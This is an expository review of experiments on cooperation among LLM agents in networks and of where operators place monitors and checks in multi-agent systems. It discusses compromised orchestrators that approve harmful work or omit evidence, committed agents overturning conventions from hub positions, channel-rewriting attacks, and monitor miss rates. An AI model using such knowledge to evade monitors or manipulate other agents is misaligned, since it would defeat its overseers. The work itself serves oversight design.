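Simulated players show a similar pattern when they learn from the rewards their actions bring (reinforcement learning). With k = 2 and b/c = 6, *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* reports more cooperation on fixed networks than on reshuffled ones, but the advantage disappears with b/c = 2. So agents don't have to copy their neighbours to benefit from fixed links.

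In other experiments, people could choose their partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their links often, but broke down when they could do so only rarely. People tended to drop defectors and link to cooperators. Although links clearly matter here, the agents' choices create the structure that supports cooperation.

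### Language models in the students' places

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the Spanish experiment with language models, using the same networks and number of rounds. They prompted each agent to maximise its own earnings. After the first round, the prompt listed the latest choices and payoffs of the agent and its neighbours, but nothing from earlier rounds.

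The researchers first ran nine open-weight models on the grid. Some models cooperated much more than others although the payoffs and links were the same, and Qwen3-32B cooperated the most. Llama variants with altered alignment also behaved differently from the originals. These differences are direct evidence that the choice of model matters.

For most of the remaining tests, the researchers used a version of Llama 4, because its average cooperation came closest to the students'. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative, averaged over all rounds:

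| Network | Students | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Irregular network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Irregular network, reshuffled | 32.2% | 36.1% |

With fixed neighbours, cooperation on the two networks differed by only 2.3 percentage points for the agents and 3.7 for the students. But with reshuffling, the agents cooperated 12.3 points more on the irregular network than on the grid. Reshuffling lowered their cooperation on the grid and raised it on the irregular network. Most of the tests were single runs, so chance may explain some of these differences. Still, the reshuffled results suggest that the number of links may sometimes affect these agents.

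The phrase "without individual fidelity" in the title means that the agents matched the students' behaviour as a group better than they matched individual students. On the grid, cooperation rates varied more among students than among agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points. The agents also reacted differently to their neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared how likely students and agents were to cooperate again after cooperating, given the same share of cooperating neighbours. On the grid, the typical gap was about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced it to about 26 points.

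The students' moody conditional cooperation therefore doesn't necessarily explain why topology made little difference to the agents. The similarity in average cooperation is also less surprising than it seems, because the researchers chose the model for that similarity. The prompt told the agents that their neighbours were human, which, according to the paper, substantially affected their behaviour. Agents that know they are dealing with other agents could behave differently on the same network.

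### One sentence compared with eight topologies

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, compared the effect of a prompt with that of network topology. Sixteen agents had 15 rounds to search a map of 101 by 101 squares for the highest score, which was 100. Each agent saw all the past guesses and scores of three fixed neighbours. The eight topologies differed in the average distance between two agents, which ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 links. All the agents used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

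With the original prompt, the agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first guesses, so a group of sixteen usually learned the score of only one square in the first round. He and colleagues then added one sentence telling the agents to make their first guess at random. This raised the average score over all rounds by 9.44 points, whereas the best and worst of the eight topologies differed by less than 3 points.

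Topology did affect the average score over all rounds when the agents started at random. Each additional link in the average distance between agents lowered the score by 1.37 points, presumably because good finds took longer to spread. With the original prompt, the estimated loss was 0.41 points, which could easily have been chance. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the sentence added to the prompt made the agents more sensitive to topology, but such an effect would make sense, since agents that all start in the same place have little new information to share.

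By the final round, topology no longer had a detectable effect. The agents had copied one another so much that their guesses were typically only two or three squares apart. Shorter routes had helped them converge sooner. The added sentence still made a difference of 6.53 points in the final round, because groups that started at random were more likely to have found the highest scores. Two statistical search programs did even better on the same networks, so the kind of agent mattered more than the topology in this comparison too.

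The ratio of more than three to one depends on what He and colleagues chose to compare. Their sentence fixed an obvious flaw in the agents' behaviour, while the topologies were fairly similar, with three links per agent and no hubs. A star or a network in separate pieces might have made a larger difference. The task also involved no conflict of interest, since the agents shared their results automatically and lost nothing by doing so. It therefore measures how well a group performs, and is only indirect evidence about cooperation in the strict sense.

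### Shared resources

Agents that all draw on one resource can affect one another without any links between them. Researchers can then vary the model, the rules or the communication without changing a topology. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced an early example, a simulation called GovSim. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and the lake fills up again. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, and the next month starts with 50.

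Most of the models tested at the time failed to preserve the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was critical to the successes. Agents also did better when their prompts made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Neither change altered the incentives, which supports the view that prompts and communication can decide the outcome.

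Later work suggests that more reasoning does not necessarily help agents cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), agents chose between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and one without these sanctions. Some conventional models sustained high contributions to the common pool, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often struggled to cooperate. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), also found that reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish those who didn't contribute. So the option to impose sanctions is not enough if agents don't use it. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may behave differently.

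### Why the results differ

*NetworkGames*, Qiu's experiment with language models, found larger effects of topology and especially of hubs. Its design differed from that of the Spanish experiment and the 2026 repetition in several ways:

| | Spanish experiment and repetition | *NetworkGames* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 625 or 604 | 50 |
| Rounds | 51 | 20 |
| Choices | One for all neighbours | Separate for each neighbour |
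| Equivalent of b/c | 5.67 | 2.33 |
| Information about others | Neighbours' choices and adjusted earnings | Partner's past moves and personality type, share of neighbours that cooperated |
| Personalities | The students' own; none assigned to the agents | Assigned by prompt |

Under the payoff rule, the Spanish experiment should have favoured cooperation. Qiu's payoffs give a ratio far below the average of four neighbours, so the theory gives no reason to expect his networks to sustain cooperation. The personalities assigned to his agents are a more likely explanation for their cooperation. Choosing separately for each neighbour may also have helped, because an agent could retaliate against one defector without hurting its other neighbours, which the students could not do.

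None of the three experiments tested the copying rule behind the hub argument, because no player saw a hub's total earnings. Any effect of hubs must have had another cause.

The main difference is probably who occupied the hubs. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues assigned students to positions at random, so the students at hubs were on average no more cooperative than the others. Qiu gave the hubs cooperative or competitive personalities. Topology may well have little effect on average cooperation when similar agents fill all positions, while an unusual agent may have more influence at a hub than at the edge. Chance differences between runs are also larger in a network of only 50.

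The percentages are not comparable either, because Qiu counted the links on which both agents cooperated, while the others counted individual choices. If 30% of agents cooperate independently of one another, both agents cooperate on only 9% of links.

### An experiment to separate the causes

He and colleagues note that comparing how much prompts and networks matter in general would take a factorial design, which tests every combination of factors. One could use three current models, three prompts (a neutral one, one that stresses the agent's own earnings and one that stresses the group's), and two ratios of benefit to cost, 3 and 6. The experiment could use four topologies: a ring in which each agent has four neighbours, a scale-free network with an average of four, and a reshuffled version of each. With 20 runs of each of the 72 combinations, 100 agents and 50 rounds, it would require 7.2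 million decisions. The number of runs matters more than the number of agents, because agents in the same run influence one another and so aren't independent observations.

Averaging over all combinations of model and prompt could hide an effect of topology. Suppose that under one prompt, 60% of agents cooperate on the ring and 40% on the scale-free network, and that another prompt reverses these figures. The average effect of topology would be zero, even though topology made a difference of 20 points under each prompt. If agents matter more than their links, cooperation should differ greatly between models and prompts, but only slightly between topologies within each combination. If network reciprocity is at work, cooperation in most models should be higher on the fixed ring than on the reshuffled one when b/c is 6, but not when it is 3.

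Testing the effect of hubs requires another comparison, with the two controls missing from Qiu's experiment. In some runs, researchers would give the cooperative prompt to five agents with few links instead of to the hubs. They would also count only the links between the other agents. Finally, they would vary whether agents see their neighbours' total earnings, average earnings or neither. If cooperative hubs make a difference only when agents see totals, the agents are likely imitating high earners, and an operator could strengthen or remove the effect by changing what the agents are shown. If the hubs make the same difference when agents see no earnings, the agents are probably responding to the hubs' behaviour.

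## The view that checks belong at hubs and orchestrators

An operator with a limited budget has to decide which agents to monitor. The simplest answer is to start with the agents that have the most links, above all the orchestrator.

The main argument for this view is that hubs carry the most traffic. If the agents in the nine-agent network use every link equally often, H takes part in five of every nine exchanges and W1 in only one. Hubs also have more influence because many neighbours respond to what they do, as in Santos and Pacheco's model and in *NetworkGames*. Orchestrators also help with accountability. An orchestrator hands out the tasks, so investigators can use its log to trace each worker's actions to an instruction, and they have one configuration to examine when something goes wrong.

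### What a monitor at the hub observes

H relays messages for 22 pairs of agents and is itself one end of eight more. A monitor at H therefore covers the shortest routes of 30 of the 36 pairs. A second monitor can cover most of the rest, but its position matters:

| Monitors at | Pairs covered | Pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| H | 30 | The six among W5, X, Y and Z |
| H and W5 | 33 | The three among X, Y and Z |
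| H and X | 35 | Y and Z |

W5 has a higher betweenness than X (15 pairs against 12), but it is the worse choice. All 15 pairs connect the company's side with the supplier's by routes that begin at H or pass through it, so the first monitor already covers them. W5 would add only the three pairs it forms with X, Y and Z. An operator should therefore choose each new monitor by what the existing ones miss, rather than by betweenness rank alone.

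X also belongs to the supplier, which may not let the company monitor it. With monitors at H and W5, the company would still see everything that passes between the two firms and miss only the supplier's internal messages.

Engineers who protect power grids and water networks face a similar problem. *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira, 2026) tests how much is lost by choosing which node to monitor from a simple centrality ranking instead of finding the best one. In its model, an attacker feeds false data into one or two nodes to do as much damage as possible without setting off an alarm, and the defender can monitor one node. Finding the best node means considering every possible attack, whereas choosing the node with the highest betweenness took about 90% less computing time. With that choice, the worst-case damage was usually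 less than 10% above the optimum in random networks of 10 to 14 nodes, and usually less than 15% above it in networks of 16 to 20 nodes. Choosing by betweenness worked better than choosing by degree.

In a standard 14-node model of a power grid, placing the monitor at the most central node instead of the best one increased the worst-case damage by less than 2%. These results are encouraging for simple rankings of nodes, although the random networks linked each pair of nodes with a probability of 50% and so had no real hubs. *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks* (Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira, 2026) develops a method for larger networks, using a measure that counts routes of every length but gives longer ones less weight.

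### Protecting hubs against an epidemic

Epidemiologists have long studied whom to vaccinate when there isn't enough vaccine for everyone, which is similar to choosing which agents to check. A harmful instruction that agents pass on behaves somewhat like an infection, and a reliable check on an agent works like a vaccination because it stops anything harmful from getting in or out.

Suppose an infection starts at a random unprotected agent in the nine-agent network and spreads to every agent it can reach. If H is immune, W1 to W4 are cut off from everyone, while W5, X, Y and Z can still infect one another. The average outbreak then reaches (4 × 1 + 4 × 4)/8 = 2.5 agents. If W1 is immune instead, the infection reaches all eight other agents. If the immune agent is chosen at random, the average outbreak is 6.6 agents.

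The difference can be much greater in large networks. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, studied an infection from which individuals recover but which they can catch again. Write λ for the rate of infection along a link relative to the rate of recovery, ⟨k⟩ for the average degree, and ⟨k²⟩ for the average of the squared degrees. The infection dies out if λ is below ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. The squares appear because an individual with many links is both more likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to more others. Protecting a random fraction g of the population has the same effect as reducing λ to λ(1 − g), so stopping the infection requires

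g = 1 − ⟨k⟩/(λ⟨k²⟩).

Suppose λ is 0.35 in two large networks that both have an average degree of 4. In the first, every agent has four links, so ⟨k²⟩ is 16 and the operator has to protect 29% of the agents. In the second, 99% of the agents have three links and 1% have 103, so ⟨k²⟩ is 115 and random protection has to cover 90%. But if the operator protects only the hubs, which are 1% of the agents, the threshold for λ rises to about 0.40 and the infection dies out.

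In simulations with a spreading rate of λ = 0.25, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that protecting the roughly 16% of nodes with the most links was enough to stop an infection in a scale-free network. Random protection failed unless it covered nearly every node. On a map of part of the internet with 6,313 nodes, protecting a random quarter of them reduced the infection by less than half. In a network where most nodes had similar numbers of links, about 38.5% needed protection whether they were targeted or chosen at random. An operator whose agents all have about the same number of links therefore gains little from targeting the most connected ones.

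### Finding hubs without a map

Targeting the hubs requires knowing which agents they are. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed a method that avoids this requirement, called acquaintance immunisation, which picks individuals at random and protects a random neighbour of each. These neighbours tend to have more links than the individuals picked first, because someone with many links is the neighbour of many others.

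In the nine-agent network, this method picks H half the time, because W1 to W4 can name only H and W5 names it with a probability of one half. A random choice would pick H one time in nine. Protecting one agent chosen by this method reduces the average outbreak to 4.5, compared with 6.6 for a randomly chosen agent and 2.5 for H. For large scale-free networks, Cohen and colleagues calculated that the method reduces the fraction that needs protection from nearly 100% to about 25%.

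*Improving immunization strategies* (2007) reports that a refined version works almost as well as full targeting. One variant asks each individual to name a neighbour whose number of links exceeds a threshold. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), a review of research on this difference between individuals and their neighbours, gives an example in which a health authority protects ten people a day. The infection peaked at 437 cases without protection, 174 with random protection, 62 with acquaintance immunisation and 16 when the authority chose the people with the most links.

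An operator could apply the same idea by reading the logs of a few random agents and monitoring the agents that recently exchanged messages with them. Recent messages are probably a better guide than the configuration. In another simulation in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, protecting the people whom random individuals would actually meet worked better than protecting their friends. Cohen and colleagues also expected their method to be harder to manipulate, since individuals don't have to report how many contacts they have. A compromised hub could not avoid a monitor just by under-reporting its own links.

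An operator with a nearly complete map can do better by ranking all the agents. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), an earlier review, lists targeting by betweenness among the most effective strategies.

The comparison with vaccination is limited because these models assume that protection always works, whereas Anthropic's check on Claude Code missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped. Even with a check, a hub that handles many harmful messages would let some through.

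### How few agents can overturn a convention

An infection can spread through a single contact, but agents may keep to an established convention even if one partner uses a different one. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention and how much their positions in the network matter.

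The agents played the naming game by choosing between two words. The eleven word pairs, such as "she" and "he", came from a test of stereotypes. Querying a language model for every move would have cost too much, so Passaro and colleagues used response policies that an earlier study had extracted from four older models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy gives the probability that the model would choose each word, given any possible memory of the last five interactions.

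The simulations had 1,000 to 100,000 agents and four topologies: a complete mesh, an uneven network with hubs and an average of 8.6 links per agent, a more even one with an average of 4.8, and a regular network with four links for everyone. (The averages are for 10,000 agents.)

With three of the models, agents agreed fastest in the complete mesh and slowest in the regular network. QwQ agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long in the regular network as in the mesh, depending on the word pair. With 16 links per agent instead of four, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama agents departed from this order for eight of the word pairs and reversed it for three of those eight.

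Hubs usually settled on a word first, mainly because they interacted more often, but their lead was small. By the study's typical figures, agents with few links took about one and a half times as long as hubs to reach the same success rate.

Topology occasionally changed which word won. GPT-4o agents almost always settled on "she" in the complete mesh, but on "he" in most runs on the regular network. Topology also affected whether the agents agreed at all. With Llama's policy and the words "young" and "old", the mesh never reached consensus, while the regular network and the more even network did in every run. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before each interaction without changing any agent's degree, consensus disappeared. The agents therefore needed fixed neighbours, presumably because small groups could settle on a word and keep reinforcing it. The network with hubs reached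 consensus in only 7% of runs with 1,000 agents and never in larger populations. Where agents could reach consensus with or without fixed neighbours, reshuffling usually sped it up.

To test an attack, the researchers started 10,000 agents with an established word and placed agents committed to the other word at the hubs, at random or among the agents with the fewest links. The table gives the median critical fraction over all models, word pairs and directions of change:

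| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The critical fraction for attacks from hubs was never larger than for attacks from random positions, which in turn was never larger than for attacks from the agents with the fewest links. Some conventions were much more robust than the median. On the most uneven network, the mean critical fraction for hubs was 9.0%, more than three times the median.

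A rough calculation helps explain why hubs are so effective. On the most uneven network, the critical fraction of committed agents is 2.5% of the population when they are the best-connected agents, 16% when they are placed at random, and 34.9% when they are the agents with the fewest links. The best-connected agents have about 55 links each and the least-connected just over four, so all three groups hold about 16% to 17% of link ends. On the more even network, the three critical fractions each correspond to about 13% of link ends. The medians combine very different cases, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that committed agents succeed once they take part in a certain share of all conversations, and that hubs reach this share with fewer agents.

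This affects how much money an operator saves by monitoring hubs. If every agent costs the same to monitor, the operator saves a lot. But if a language model does the monitoring and the operator pays for every token it reads, the cost depends on how many messages the monitored agents handle. Monitoring the hubs, 2.6% of the agents, could then cost about as much as monitoring a random 16%, because both groups handle a similar amount of traffic.

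The study measured how hard an attack is and did not test any checks. If an operator protected the largest hubs, an attacker could target the agents with the next most links, so protecting the hubs would probably make an attack harder by less than the difference between 3% and 16% suggests.

Llama was an exception here too. In six of nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn the word that the population liked less, so the position of those agents hardly mattered. Conventions on two other pairs could collapse without any committed agents. Topology also affected Llama differently. When committed agents were placed at random, overturning Phi-4's preferred words took 28.8% of the population in the complete mesh but only 12.8% in the regular network. For Llama, it took 23.7% in the complete mesh and 30.7% in the regular network.

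The task was also very simple. The agents chose between two words and could not ask for reasons, consult a source or refuse an instruction. An orchestrator that can do these things may be harder to persuade. But it can also give orders, which no agent in the naming game could do.

### Orchestrators and the spread of errors

An orchestrator can inspect the workers' results before it combines them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets. In the independent design, agents work separately and a final step joins their results without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews it over several rounds. In the decentralised design, agents debate each other.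 The hybrid design adds some links between workers to the centralised design.

| Design | Error amplification | Extra tokens compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 263% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 515% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 285% |

Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from the agents' logs, as the extra work that coordination failures caused, so the first figure does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. When error amplification is measured by the share of tasks that failed, the factors are only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents completed 46.6% of tasks and independent teams 37.0%. Error amplification also did not help predict performance once the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

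Whether teams with an orchestrator outperformed a single agent depended on the task. They did 80.8% better at financial analysis, where several agents could research different aspects at once. They did 50.3% worse at planning in Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before and dividing the work mostly created extra messages.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of why central review can help. Suppose that n workers each make an error with probability p, independently of one another, and that a single remaining error spoils the result. If the orchestrator catches each error with probability d, the result is wrong with probability

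1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

With five workers and p = 10%, the chance of failure is 41% without review and 23% if the orchestrator catches half of the errors. In this model, n workers without review are at most n times as likely to fail as one worker. The teams in the experiments had no more than four workers, which confirms that the factor of 17.2 measures something other than wrong answers.

Much therefore depends on d, the share of errors that the orchestrator catches. In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) built a star-shaped system that estimates insurance risks. A central hub passes work between four agents, which prepare the data, build a statistical model, review both steps and explain the results. If the reviewing agent finds a problem, the hub can send the work back or stop the process.

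The hub also estimates the probability that the whole workflow has succeeded. For each step, it computes a confidence score from the probabilities that the language model assigned to the words it wrote. It then combines the scores using a Bayesian network, which represents how each step depends on earlier ones. In one example, most steps scored around 80%, but the whole workflow scored only 55%. A monitor at an individual worker would not detect this accumulated risk.

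Custers and Aslansefat then tested the system on 20 datasets to which they had added errors. It detected the problem in 45%, 65% or 90% of cases, depending on which of three small language models the agents used. If an orchestrator caught workers' errors at these rates, the 41% failure rate in the example above would fall to 25%, 16% or 5%.

The confidence score hardly responded to the errors. With Llama 2, it averaged 73% on both the original and the altered data, the highest of the three models, even though Llama 2 missed more than half of the problems. The hub received information from every step, but its central position was of little use because the score mostly reflected the language model's confidence in its own words.

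### When the hub itself fails

Critics object that a hub is a single point of failure. If H stops working, W1 to W4 lose contact with everyone. If H gives a bad instruction, it can mislead all five workers, as Anthropic's lead agent did with several of its subagents.

An orchestrator's review of its workers also doesn't catch the orchestrator's own mistakes. Suppose the review catches 90% of the five workers' errors, which leaves a failure rate of 4.9%. If the orchestrator makes a fatal mistake in 5% of tasks, the total rises to 9.7%, almost the same as the 10% failure rate of one worker without review.

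A compromised orchestrator is even more dangerous, because it can approve harmful work or leave evidence out of its summaries. This is a good reason to put a check at the orchestrator, but the orchestrator should not perform that check itself. The operator can run a separate monitor that the orchestrator cannot edit or switch off, and give it the workers' original messages as well as the orchestrator's summaries. The monitor can still make mistakes, but a fault in the orchestrator no longer disables it.

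Counting links can also overstate the danger, since tests of individual channels suggest that a well-connected endpoint can lower a channel's risk. An operator choosing which of two agents to check should therefore consider what each can do as well as how many others it can reach. A worker with access to payments may need a check more than a hub that only forwards search results.

### What central steering costs

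Whoever controls the hubs can also steer the other agents, as in the persuasion campaigns that de Curtò and de Zarzà simulated. The restrictions that lowered cooperation from 87% to 77% in their simulations are themselves a central check, which they call Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance. It rejects campaigns that use fear or misleading claims, or that exceed a maximum intensity. It then chooses among the rest by weighing the expected gain in cooperation against the risk of manipulation. Finally, it reduces the agents' exposure to the chosen campaign by 30% and makes the effect fade faster.

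The restrictions raised the agents' autonomy from 0.867 to 0.985 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also reduced the difference in exposure between hubs and agents with few links from 0.493 to 0.082. A simpler check, which rejected the forbidden campaigns but then always chose the most intense one left, produced 80% cooperation and an autonomy score of 0.960. Rejecting the worst campaigns therefore prevented most of the loss of autonomy.

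However, de Curtò and de Zarzà defined autonomy by a formula:

autonomy = 1 − 0.18q,

where q is the average of each agent's exposure to campaigns multiplied by its susceptibility. The same product raises an agent's chance of cooperating. Less exposure therefore means more autonomy and less cooperation by definition, and the size of the loss depends on the researchers' choice of 0.18. The simulation shows how such a trade-off could work, but it can't tell an operator how much autonomy real agents would lose.

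The researchers also multiplied measures of cooperation, autonomy, honesty of information and fairness into one score. The restricted system scored 0.741 and the unrestricted one 0.645, even though the restricted system had less cooperation. An operator who cared only about cooperation would prefer the unrestricted system, so it is important that others can inspect a central check. The check in the simulation rejected 23 of 60 campaigns and recorded a reason for each rejection, which would let an outside auditor examine how its power was used.

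## The view that checks belong on the most consequential channels

Much of the traffic through a hub may make no difference to the final result. On this view, an operator should find the channels where a wrong message would change the outcome and no other agent would correct it, and put the checks there. The expected benefit of a check on a channel is roughly the product of three probabilities:

P(a wrong message enters the channel) × P(it changes the outcome) × P(the check catches it).

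A diagram of the network doesn't reliably show whether a message changes the outcome. Suppose W1 and W2 in the nine-agent network both look up the delivery date of an order, while only W3 reads the refund policy. If W1 reports a wrong date, H can notice that W2 reported a different one, but H has nothing to compare with W3's report if W3 misquotes the policy. The links of W1 and W3 still look the same on the diagram, since each is a bridge on the paths between eight pairs of agents.

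### Choosing checks that don't overlap

Checks on channels can overlap, as monitors on agents do. Of the 18 pairs that the link between W5 and X carries, 15 also use the link between H and W5, so once the link between H and W5 has a check, a check between W5 and X adds only three pairs. A check between H and W1 adds four, although that link carries only eight pairs, because W1's routes to H, W2, W3 and W4 don't pass through W5.

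Greedy selection takes this into account. At each step, the operator adds the check that contributes most to what the existing checks already cover:

| Link added | Pairs it carries | New pairs | Total covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| H–W5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| H–W1 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| H–W2 | 8 | 3 | 27 |
| W5–X | 18 | 3 | 30 |

The method works well when returns diminish, which has an exact definition. Let F(S) be the value of a set of checks S, and let T be a larger set that contains S. Returns diminish if a further check e never adds more to T than to S:

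F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {e}) − F(T).

Mathematicians call such a function submodular. The number of covered pairs is an example, since the link between W5 and X adds 18 pairs if it is chosen first but only three if it is chosen after H–W5.

Greedy selection can still miss the best combination. Suppose check A would catch errors 1, 2, 3 and 4, check B errors 1, 2 and 5, and check C errors 3, 4 and 6. With a budget of two checks, the greedy method picks A first and catches five errors in total, while B and C together catch all six. *Social Sensor Placement in Large Scale Networks* (2013), a paper on monitoring social networks, credits Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher with the result that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value if returns diminish and extra checks never do harm.

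*A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) gives the main step of the proof. Suppose the best set of k checks is worth g more than the operator's current set. Adding all k of those checks would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least g/k on its own. The greedy choice closes at least as much, which leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. For two checks it is 25%, so the greedy method gets at least 75% of the best value. In the example with six errors, it got 83%.

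In 2007, Leskovec and others applied the method to outbreaks that spread through a network. In the version in Leskovec's (2017) lecture slides, the planner knows when each past outbreak reached each node and chooses which nodes to monitor within a budget. One application is deciding which blogs to read to learn of new stories. The planner can aim to detect as many outbreaks as possible, detect them early, or limit how many nodes they reach.

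These aims can favour different positions. Suppose errors in the nine-agent network start equally often at W1 and Y, and spread by one link per step. A monitor at either H or W5 detects them after two steps on average, but by then they have reached an average of 3.5 agents if the monitor is at H and five if it is at W5.

Leskovec and others also made greedy selection faster. A check can't add more later than it did earlier, so the program can skip recalculating any check whose old value is below the best new one. After H–W5 is chosen, for example, H–W1 adds four pairs, so the program doesn't need to recalculate Y–Z, which covered only one at the start. In the worst case, though, the shortcut saves no recalculation.

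### When a second check is worth more than the first

Additional checks bring diminishing returns when detecting an error once is enough, for example because the operator then stops the whole run, but they need not when each check only blocks messages on its own channel. For example, a false claim from Y might reach X directly or through Z. A check on only the channel from Y to X, or only the one from Z to X, leaves the other route open, while checks on both keep the claim from reaching X. A greedy method that evaluates one check at a time would therefore find no benefit in adding either.

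Itkin (2026), in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, found a similar limit. In his model, cheap agents repeatedly move towards the average opinion of their neighbours, while a few expensive "correctors" each pull one agent towards the truth. Adding correctors brings diminishing returns, even if they differ in strength. The 63% guarantee therefore holds for any budget if a greedy method tries every starting set of up to three correctors, then adds more by comparing each one's benefit with its cost. But the proof covers only correctors placed on agents and fails for changes to links. In numerical tests, Itkin found no exceptions to diminishing returns in 6,000 cases that met the conditions of his theorem, and about 170 in 6,000 that did not. Greedy selection of channels may still work well in practice, but an operator can't assume the guarantee applies.

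Itkin also asked whether to use a few strong correctors or many medium ones. In his tests with Qwen3 models of different sizes, the benefits of size tapered off for checking facts and mathematics, which favours many medium correctors. For tracing what a piece of code does, the benefits grew with size, which can favour a few strong ones.

### Ranking channels before an attack

The outbreak method needs records of past outbreaks, which the operator of a new network doesn't have. The method in *MESA* ranks channels without any data on attacks. It treats the two directions of a link as separate channels, and starts with six features of the topology:

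| Feature of the channel | Effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Betweenness | Raises it |
| Bottleneck: 1 if there is no other route, otherwise 1 − 1/(length of the shortest detour) | Raises it |
| Bridge: 1 if there is no other route, otherwise 0 | Raises it |
| Degree of the better-connected endpoint | Lowers it |
| Number of channels leaving the sender | Lowers it |
| Number of channels entering the receiver | Lowers it |

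The last three features lower the estimate because well-connected agents have more opportunities to compare a message with others.

Two further features come from running the system on ordinary tasks. The researchers remove one channel at a time and measure how much accuracy falls, which tests whether the work depends on that channel. They then restore the channel but mask its messages, replacing them with filler that suits the sender's role but contains no information. This tests whether the work depends on what the messages contain. If H only needs a signal that W1 has finished, accuracy will fall when the channel is removed but not when its messages are masked.

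To combine the eight features, the researchers rank all the channels of a network from 0 to 1 on each feature except the bridge feature, which stays at 0 or 1. Tied channels share their average rank. The researchers reverse the features that lower the risk, so that higher values always mean more risk, and take the plain average of all eight.

Applied to the nine-agent network, with messages in both directions on every link, the six topology features alone give these scores:

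| Link | Pairs carried | Other route | Higher degree of the two ends | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W5–X | 18 | None | 3 | 0.71 |
| H–W5 | 20 | None | 5 | 0.61 |
| H–W1 (and W2 to W4) | 8 | None | 5 | 0.59 |
| Y–Z | 1 | Two links | 2 | 0.40 |
| X–Y and X–Z | 7 | Two links | 3 | 0.34 |

The link to the supplier ranks above the hub's busiest link because H's many connections raise the score of H–W5. The method also scores each channel separately and ignores overlap. Checks on the two highest-scoring links would cover 23 pairs, one fewer than the greedy choice.

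The researchers also considered three other features. One was meant to measure whether the receiver could find the same information elsewhere, but it mostly reflected how many other messages the receiver had. Another, the change in the receiver's immediate response, added 0.3 percentage points to the share of attacks that the top 20% of channels covered. The third, closeness to the final decision, reduced that share by 4.4 points. By comparison, removal added 14.3 points and masking added 19.4.

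### How well the ranking worked

The experiments used eight topologies of five to seven agents each, including a star, a chain, a ring, a complete mesh and two random networks. They used five open-weight models, but the tests of the ranking used only the three smaller ones. In the customer service task, agents decided on refunds, exchanges and repairs. One agent could see the customer's records and another the company's policy, so they had to share information to reach the right decision. Agents also worked on programming problems and a debate task, in which they all saw the same question.

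For each attack, a language model rewrote the messages on one channel so that they were relevant but wrong. All the agents otherwise behaved as usual. An attack succeeded if the system failed a task that it had got right without the attack.

In customer service, about 35% of attacks succeeded in the chain and 10% in the mesh, where agents had other routes to the same information. The average success rate in the debate task was at most about 7%. Attacks also succeeded far more often on some channels than on others. In customer service, the 20% of channels with the most successful attacks accounted for 59% of the successes. The researchers picked these channels after seeing the results, which exaggerates the concentration somewhat. If ten channels were equally vulnerable, with a 30% success rate over 20 tasks, the two with the most successful attacks would account for about 29% of the successes,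 so chance can't explain most of the 59%.

The next question is whether the ranking finds these channels in advance. The researchers calculated it on one half of the tasks, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table shows the share of successful attacks in customer service that had entered through the selected channels:

| Method of selection | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|
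| All eight features | 33.9% | 42.9% |
| Topology features only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| Random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Oracle (uses the attack results) | 39.6% | not stated |

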